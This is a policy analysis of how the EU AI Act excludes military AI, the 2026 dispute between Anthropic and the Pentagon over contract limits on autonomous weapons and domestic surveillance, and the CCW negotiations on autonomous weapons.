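Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. It also describes public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, particularly where armies use lethal force.

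*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) lists the main treaties on the laws of war, including the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 with their later protocols. These treaties require armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, for example, whatever technology they use. But Constantino and van der Linden point out that enforcement often comes years after a violation, if at all. The treaties also say little about how companies should build and test a system. The main exception is a duty in the first protocol of 1977 to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

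The argument from international law does not cover intelligence agencies, which mostly work outside armed conflict. Recital 24 instead justifies their exclusion from the Act by their special operational needs and the national rules that apply to them. Constantino and van der Linden accept that this may work in the Netherlands, where a 2017 law requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy models. They are less confident about countries whose services have a record of questionable practices.

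Experts disagree about whether the EU could have covered military AI. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) writes that the Act could never apply directly to defence because the EU has no authority there. In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, Torregrosa Basco (2026) argues that because the EU can make laws on research, trade and the internal market, it could regulate how companies develop and sell military AI, even if it could not tell armies how to use it.

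Torregrosa Basco has the better argument on this point. In 2009 the EU used its powers over the internal market to adopt directives on defence procurement and on trade in defence products between member states. Member states can depart from such laws to protect their essential security interests, so an EU law on military AI would have had gaps. But excluding military AI completely was also a political choice. Torregrosa Basco reports that some governments objected late in the negotiations because they feared the rules would make European companies less competitive.

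### One system in four situations

Suppose a Belgian company makes software that finds people in drone footage and marks those who seem to be carrying weapons. The company's duties, and those of its customers, depend on who receives the software and for what purpose.

| Situation | Who has duties under the Act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells only to an army | Nobody | None | None |
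| The army lends the software to the border police | The border police; possibly the company | The police must meet the requirements for high-risk systems; the company may have to help them | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 if the police started earlier |
| The company sells to the army and the border police from the start | The company and the border police | The company must meet the requirements for high-risk systems; the police must use the software properly | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 if the first sale was earlier |
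| The company sells only to an army, but builds on a general-purpose model that is also on the civilian market | The developer of the model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

The loan to the border police is the most complicated case. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes finding or identifying people in border control, so the software becomes a high-risk system when the police start using it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists three changes that can make someone other than the original supplier responsible for a system: putting a new name on it, changing its purpose or substantially modifying it. The police have changed the software's purpose, so they must meet the high-risk requirements as if they had developed it themselves.

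Whoever converts a system may need the original supplier's help. Under the 2026 amendment, that supplier must hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But suppliers are exempt if they clearly specify that customers may not turn their product into a high-risk system. A defence company could put this condition in every contract. It could also argue that it never had any duties because the Act didn't cover its sale to the army.

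The date from which the police must comply is also open to dispute. If the loan begins before December 2027, the exemption for older systems can give the police until August 2030. If it begins later, the requirements should apply at once, unless the army's original purchase counts as the first sale on the EU market. The amendment does not specify whether it does. The Act's bans on certain uses already apply to the police in either case.

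When the company sells to both the police and the army from the start, it has to meet the high-risk requirements itself. The police must follow the company's instructions, have trained staff supervise the software and assess its effects on fundamental rights. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that such suppliers will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This is too strong, because an army can use the compliant version too. A second version makes sense only if the army wants something that the civilian rules would make slow or impossible, such as training on secret footage that the company cannot document.

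The Act applies separately to companies that supply AI systems and to those that supply general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*), but the military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only systems. A developer whose general-purpose model is on the European market therefore keeps its duties even if armies use the model. The Belgian company has no duties under the Act as long as it sells only to the army.

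A model built solely for armed forces is harder to classify. Article 2(3), read literally, does not exclude it, but the reasons in recital 24 suggest that lawmakers would have wanted to exclude it.

### Can anyone assess a secret system later?

Critics argue that the rule for converted systems applies too late. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that once a military system reaches the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data, trained the models or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that systems trained under military conditions may fail to meet EU standards, for example because their data is secret or comes from people who never agreed to its use.

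Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is already governed, because defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". For example, an army that buys drone software will normally test it and can refuse to pay if it fails.

Gambula is right that these army tests exist, but software could pass them easily and still send border guards after hundreds of unarmed people. Suppose the Belgian software flags 95% of armed people and 5% of unarmed people. On a battlefield where 500 of 1,000 people are armed, it flags 475 of them and 25 others, so 95% of its alerts are correct. At a border where only 20 of 10,000 people are armed, it flags 19 of them and 499 others, so fewer than 4% of its alerts are correct.

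Testing the system again when it is converted to police use would reveal this problem even without the system's history, but it could not reconstruct missing records of the training data. If the police followed the Act strictly, they could not use a high-risk system without those records, so military secrecy would prevent the conversion rather than lead to the use of an unchecked system.

Enforcement is the weak point. For most high-risk uses, including this one, the Act lets the responsible organisation carry out its own conformity assessment. The border police would therefore assess the system they wanted to borrow, although an independent authority could check their work later. Constantino and van der Linden also doubt that anything guarantees compliance when military systems enter civilian use.

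Some evidence suggests that technology moves between military and civilian use. Besliu reports that Israeli military intelligence has used facial recognition software from Corsight, a company that also has civilian customers. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, has supported two AI projects worth 18 million and 13.5 million euros that involve companies with both military and civilian products. One of these companies, Hensoldt, said that nobody had used its military sensors or mission computers for civilian purposes. No EU institution has the authority to track the systems after the projects end, so an unreported conversion to civilian use would be hard to discover.

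### National security and public security

Border police might try to avoid the Act by claiming to be protecting national security. The Act excludes national security but covers law enforcement and public security, and EU case law does not clearly separate national security from the other two.

The leading judgment is *La Quadrature du Net* from 2020, in which the EU's Court of Justice examined national laws that made telecommunications companies keep data about their customers. The Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. But as Vogiatzoglou notes, EU law defines public security in similar terms, and also mentions threats to public institutions and the survival of the population.

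The Court distinguished national security from public security mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. National security requires a serious threat that is present or foreseeable, while the general and permanent risk of crime or unrest is a matter of public security. The Act therefore applies if the police fly drones all year to look for smugglers, but the same flight might count as national security if they learn that an armed group plans to attack a border town this week. The Court set no fixed point at which such a threat becomes general again, and a company cannot know in advance which threats its customers will face.

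The judgment also raises doubts about the exclusion itself. The Court held that EU law still applied when governments required private companies to store data for national security purposes, but the AI Act's exclusion covers private companies as well as public authorities. According to Verfassungsblog's article, this arguably contradicts the case law, which would override the Act.

That conclusion is uncertain because the Court was interpreting a directive on electronic communications that excluded only state activities. The Court contrasted this with an older data protection directive that excluded security matters regardless of who handled the data. Article 2(3) resembles the older directive, so the Court might well accept its exclusion.

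No case seems to have tested the scope of the Act's exclusions yet. The Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans call for reading the exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But about a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. For now, national governments mostly decide what counts as national security.

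Even if the police successfully claimed national security, some other rules would still apply to them. Data protection law can apply, for instance when the footage or other personal data came from a private company. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, although the newer Council of Europe treaty on AI does not require its parties to apply it to national security.

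### How civilian rules reach armed forces

Civilian AI rules can affect armies that are not bound by them. Cheverton argues that defence officials have paid too little attention to this because they assume that exclusions will protect them. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored Cheverton's report, which may partly explain its focus on burdens on the armed forces.

Armies buy much of their AI from companies that mainly serve civilians. If the duties for general-purpose models led a developer to delay a model or remove a feature, military users would be affected too. Limits on police use could also make military products more expensive. Suppose a surveillance tool costs 20 million euros to develop, with an army paying half and several police forces together paying the other half. If the police could no longer use the tool, the army would have to pay the full 20 million, even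 though the rules for the army had not changed.

Armed forces might also voluntarily adopt some of the AI Act's technical standards, which the law does not require them to follow. Cheverton recommends that they follow civilian standards as far as possible, because this makes products cheaper and easier to combine. Military and civilian drones that share airspace, for example, need compatible safety rules. NATO's office for military standards could decide which civilian standards to adopt.

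Privacy and copyright law limit the data companies can use to train AI, including companies that later sell to armies. Differences between countries' data rules can also make it harder for allies to share data. Cheverton adds that public registers of AI systems could create a security risk if they helped an enemy work out which commercial models a military tool depends on.

These are possible effects, and Cheverton does not measure their size. Some would help armies, since soldiers can more easily trust a model with good documentation and safety tests. A supplier's own conditions can matter as much as the law, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

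### How export control draws the line

The EU regulates exports of dual-use products under a separate law, Regulation 2021/821. The regulation covers goods, software and technology, and uses one test based on what an item is and another based on how the buyer may use it.

The regulation has a long list of items, defined mainly by their technical characteristics. An exporter needs a licence for anything on the list, even if the buyer is a university or a hospital. One entry on thermal cameras, for example, exempts those that record no more than nine frames per second. A company can measure the frame rate before it knows anything about its customer.

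The use test applies to items that are not on the list. A company needs a licence if the authorities inform it that a product may help to make weapons of mass destruction, or may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. A similar rule covers surveillance technology that a government might use for repression. A company that already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, which then decide whether it needs a licence. Purely military goods fall under separate national controls.

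Before exporting its drones, the Belgian company would have to check whether the cameras and other parts were on the list. Ordinary image-recognition software sold separately might not be listed, but the company could still need a licence to send it to the army of a country under an embargo. Export controls can apply because of that army's use of the software, which the AI Act would not regulate.

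Technical lists become outdated as products improve, and software is harder to describe by measurable features than a camera is. Rules based on use depend on information that the seller may not have, and buyers can lie or change their minds. The AI Act uses a technical threshold to identify the riskiest general-purpose models, but relies on purpose to separate military from civilian systems.

The EU could answer part of Ajanovic's objection about secrecy by requiring some developers to keep civilian-standard records from the start, even if their first customer is an army. The requirement would apply to listed types of system that are especially likely to move into civilian use, such as those that recognise people. The records could remain secret until someone wanted to convert the system for civilian use. Such a law would regulate companies rather than armies, so it would fit the powers that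 Torregrosa Basco thinks the EU already has, but the governments that insisted on the military exclusion would probably resist it.

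## Anthropic and the Pentagon: one model for civilian and military customers

The EU separates civilian from military AI by law, but a company can also use its contracts to limit how its AI is used. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the government's measures, though neither decision depended on whether the two uses were acceptable.

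### The contract and its two exceptions

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In mid-2025 it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used them for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, among other things.

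Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One was on mass domestic surveillance. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. He considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal.

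The other prohibition concerned fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough and proper safeguards did not exist. He says the Department did not accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. Unlike his objection to surveillance, which is mainly one of principle, this objection could disappear as the technology and its safeguards improve.

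### The demand and the sanctions

The dispute grew out of a general change in policy. In a memo dated 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every AI contract within 180 days. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, also used the memo to demand models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which would tie the military closely to products that companies design mainly for civilians.

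Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new clause. Amodei refused on 26 February. He reported that the Department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to force the company to drop its safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential, though a government can depend on a product and still distrust its supplier.

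On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which he made formal on 3 March. Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security law.

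According to NTD, the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore about who sets the limits, not a planned operation. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The government applied the label twice, under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company challenged each decision in a separate court on 9 March.

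| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First decision | 26 March: the court blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the label |
| Ruling | 27 August: the measures were illegal | 25 September: the label was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
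| Next step | The government was expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also examined Trump's order to the other agencies. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government went wrong by using powers outside the contract to punish a supplier for its refusal and criticism.

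The majority in Washington held that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in the Department's own systems and those its contractors run for it. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas doubted that the current model's behaviour mattered much, because AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

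The judges' worry about opacity is reasonable, since no customer can inspect a large model the way it can inspect hardware. But the worry applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. The difference was that the Department distrusted Anthropic. Lin traced the government's measures to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority in Washington deferred to the Department's judgement.

Together the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems but let other federal agencies use it. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty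 about what counts as a supply chain risk.

The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a fairly small basis for a prediction.

### What OpenAI and others agreed to

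OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set some limits but allow the Department to use its models "for all lawful purposes", much the same wording that Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Department policy "requires human control". If the Department stopped requiring human control, this clause alone would no longer prevent that use. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text cites a Department directive dated January 2023, but the phrase about human control has no date.

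OpenAI relies at least as much on technical limits. The models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that the company controls, and its security-cleared staff help oversee them. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon. This is plausible for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre, and the filters would then have to catch the misuse.

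The first version of the contract ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics found this vague, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced stricter terms, as The Intercept (2026) reports. The new clause prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. On paper, the Department gave OpenAI a limit fairly close to one Anthropic had wanted, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic.

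The terms that Google and xAI accepted are less clear. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Department was testing their models and OpenAI's as replacements for Claude. Hegseth's deadline for adding "any lawful use" to all AI contracts passed in July, so Google's and xAI's contracts presumably contain the clause too.

### A contract in place of an international rule

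None of the international arrangements for civilian AI could have settled this dispute, because the UN's Panel and Dialogue, China's WAICO, the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act all exclude military or defence uses. States have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Besliu cites the dispute as an example of how unclear the line between civilian and military AI has become.

Some general international law applies, including the laws of war and a UN human rights treaty, ratified by the United States, that prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. But neither settles whether an AI model may choose targets alone, or whether an agency may use one to analyse location data it has bought. In practice, two prohibitions in a supplier's contract limited these uses.

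Contract terms have real advantages as a form of governance. A company can write them in weeks, while a treaty takes years, and can adapt them as it learns what its models do badly. It can also build some of them into the product, as OpenAI does with its filters. A general-purpose model makes such terms more important, because the company that decides how Claude treats an office worker's request also influences what a military planner can do with it. (Anthropic does make some custom models for national security customers, so the two do not always use identical software.)

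This approach also has drawbacks. The public usually cannot read the terms, and The Intercept had to sue for the records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). A company can also change its terms or negotiate different ones with each customer. Anthropic's surveillance exception protected only people in the United States, because Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

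Terms are also hard to enforce once anyone can download a model. In 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese military published a paper on a tool they had built with Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president but not the management of an AI company, and elected officials have to answer for the wars they fight. The argument is also practical, because soldiers need software that will not stop working when its supplier objects to a mission. Amodei accepts much of this, and wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that private companies should have no role in operational decisions.

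Anthropic argues that a supplier need not sell its product for every legal purpose. The developer often knows better than the customer where a model is likely to fail, and its staff may have moral objections to some uses. A company that makes an unreliable targeting system could share moral, if not legal, responsibility for the deaths the system causes.

The government's position is weaker where no law covers a use. Suppose an agency buys the phone locations of 10 million Americans and uses an AI model to work out where each of them sleeps, works and worships. If no law forbids this, "any lawful use" allows it. But Congress never chose to permit it, since lawmakers wrote most of the rules before a machine could do this work cheaply. The agency that wants the information would decide whether to go ahead. The Department's rules on autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, because they are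 largely its own policy, which it can rewrite.

However, a company's refusal is no more democratic. If Anthropic may refuse to analyse the locations, another company may refuse to help defend an ally that its owners dislike. Anthropic answers that its exceptions cover broad types of use, not particular operations. This distinction is useful because a customer can read a general exception before signing but cannot plan for an objection raised in the middle of a war. A supplier that states its limits in advance therefore has a fairly good case for filling a gap in the law temporarily, though only a legislature can fill it properly.

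The democratic objection to a refusal is much weaker when the government can easily find another supplier. The Department remained free to buy other models, and by 11 September it was close to moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, with a target of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That target was slightly later than the 180 days the Department had allowed. The change took time, during what the Washington court called "an active military conflict", but Anthropic could not veto it and had offered to keep supplying Claude, at nominal cost, until the Department could switch.

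The same fact makes supplier terms a weak limit. If four companies offer models that are good enough, a use is blocked only if all four refuse it. Even if each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The real chance is probably lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies.

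If only one company had a suitable model, its refusal would block the use completely. The government would then have a much stronger case for overriding the company. But a law passed for that purpose, with compensation and court review, would be easier to defend than a label meant for security threats.

### The UN institute's guidelines for companies

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is trying to create common standards for suppliers. It launched a project on responsible industry behaviour with the UN human rights office in February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain three weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum (UNIDIR, 2026). The project will produce voluntary principles and practical guidelines. UNIDIR is still developing them through its new centre on AI and security, and it planned consultations in October with defence companies, software developers, subcontractors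 and investors, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

The project focuses on companies because they make many important choices long before an army uses a system (Khotcholava, 2026, *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, gives the example of the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. Suppose a program scores vehicles from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be military. If the company sets the threshold at 60 instead of 90, the program will flag more enemy trucks but also more buses. Every army that buys the program gets the lower threshold unless it changes the setting.

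Common guidelines could make supplier limits harder to avoid. If all the main developers agreed that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone, an army could not get around that limit by changing supplier. Governments could also copy the guidelines into their purchasing rules, which is one of the uses UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes. This would probably help smaller countries most, because they have fewer experts and less bargaining power than the Pentagon. A rule on how much notice a supplier must give before withdrawing a model would address one of the US government's better arguments.

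The guidelines would have less effect on the American dispute. A company that followed guidelines stricter than the law would still face the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", and contributing to the project creates no obligations. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are not among them, though some contributors chose to remain anonymous. Competition law may also limit how far rivals can agree to refuse the same customer, so the guidelines might have to leave that decision to each company.

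Companies could also weaken the guidelines while helping to write them. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) notes that states want to keep governance decisions to themselves, but warns that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. For example, a company that sells targeting software has good reason to prefer a guideline on keeping records to one that rules out a profitable use. Governments will struggle to spot this influence if most people who understand the software work for the companies that sell it.

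## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

Anthropic's contract terms mattered so much in its dispute with the Pentagon partly because states have no treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a text, without deciding whether it will be binding. The UN General Assembly in New York has voted by a large majority to call for negotiations, but it cannot require states to negotiate. Governments that want a treaty may therefore have to choose between a text that Russia and the United States accept and a stricter one that both would probably refuse to join.

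### A convention that works by consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, including ones on mines, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Rules on autonomous weapons would become the sixth protocol.

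The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They adopted their last new protocol in 2003. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement", which rewards states for withholding their agreement. Magnus Løvold quotes her in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), an article for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

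Consensus has not always produced weak rules, however. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before armies had started using them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, does the detailed work on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) traces that phrase back through earlier decisions. The instrument could be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same draft. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote that draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

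### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, much as the Caribbean declaration does. The restrictions would limit how armies use all other autonomous weapons. A treaty of this kind might ban a drone that changes its own definition of a target during a mission, but allow one that attacks only tanks, inside a marked area, for one hour.

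The group's report begins by describing the weapons it covers. A late draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called them a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The final version excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The description would therefore cover a drone that circles over a valley until it finds a tank, but not a missile that steers itself to a bridge chosen by an officer.

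The report also lists measures that states should take to comply with the laws of war, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026):

- keep the weapons under responsible human command and control
- limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target
- make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible
- guard against bias in data and models, and against operators who trust the machine too much
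- hold people responsible for the weapon's use, since they cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine

Governments disagree about how significant this is. France told a preparatory meeting in September that the report "confirms the double approach" of prohibitions and regulations, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC thinks the group failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and only confirmed general principles of existing law.

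The ICRC's reading seems more accurate. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so repeating that rule adds little. A specific ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would have added more, but it was dropped from the final text despite wide support. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

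The description of the weapons is still useful because a future treaty would need something similar. American diplomats called it a significant advance because agreement on one had "long eluded" the group.

### What governments wanted from the Review Conference

The group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, suggested a slower timetable. The United States wanted a voluntary text.

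| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is reasonable, but binding rules can change too, as they did when the CCW's parties rewrote their protocol on mines in 1996.

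Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition on autonomous weapons. It accepted that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

China's position was less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. In 2018 it had backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would have qualified.

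The larger European powers were less insistent than Austria or Ireland. France could accept a mandate for negotiations but would settle for whatever won consensus. Italy expected to refine the group's description of the weapons in a future negotiation. Britain praised the CCW and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

### A week without an agenda

The week before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia held up two smaller CCW meetings by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the day and stop if any party complained of "politicised" remarks. Russia was targeting the EU, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The same dispute prevented the Review Conference from adopting its agenda or rules of procedure, so delegates worked informally all week.

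Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, but its wording weakened as the deadline approached. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second had been removed.

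Løvold's employer wants a treaty, and the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. But *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports much the same account of the wording from Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will write an instrument that specifies how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. It will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will report to the CCW's annual meeting on 10–12 November. The group must finish in 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

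Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The legal news service Jurist reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed the outcome but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

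The mandate is a small step forward because the group must now write the instrument itself, when previously it had to produce only the elements of one. Losing the word "negotiate" may not matter much in practice, since diplomats will bargain over the text anyway. It is more serious that the mandate no longer mentions "prohibitions and restrictions", because if Austria proposes a ban on unpredictable weapons in March, Russia can answer that the mandate does not require any bans. Russia or the United States could also block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

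### How many states want a treaty?

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots put the number of supportive states at 98. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than Jurist's description of the same count, which says that 98 states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were "open to" it. France, for example, was open to negotiations but would have accepted less, so the number of states that would have insisted on a treaty is probably lower than 98. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes Swissinfo's report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiations. That fits the figure but may rely on the same count.

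By September more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 CCW parties among such states. About 130 countries have at some point signalled support for a treaty, including many that adopted the regional declarations in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa.

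All of these figures show wide support, but they have little effect on the result in Geneva, where the CCW decides by consensus and any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. If all 98 states were CCW parties, they would make up 77% of the membership, enough for a two-thirds majority.

### The votes in New York

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, and the majority wins. The Assembly's committee on disarmament has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

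| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument within the CCW |

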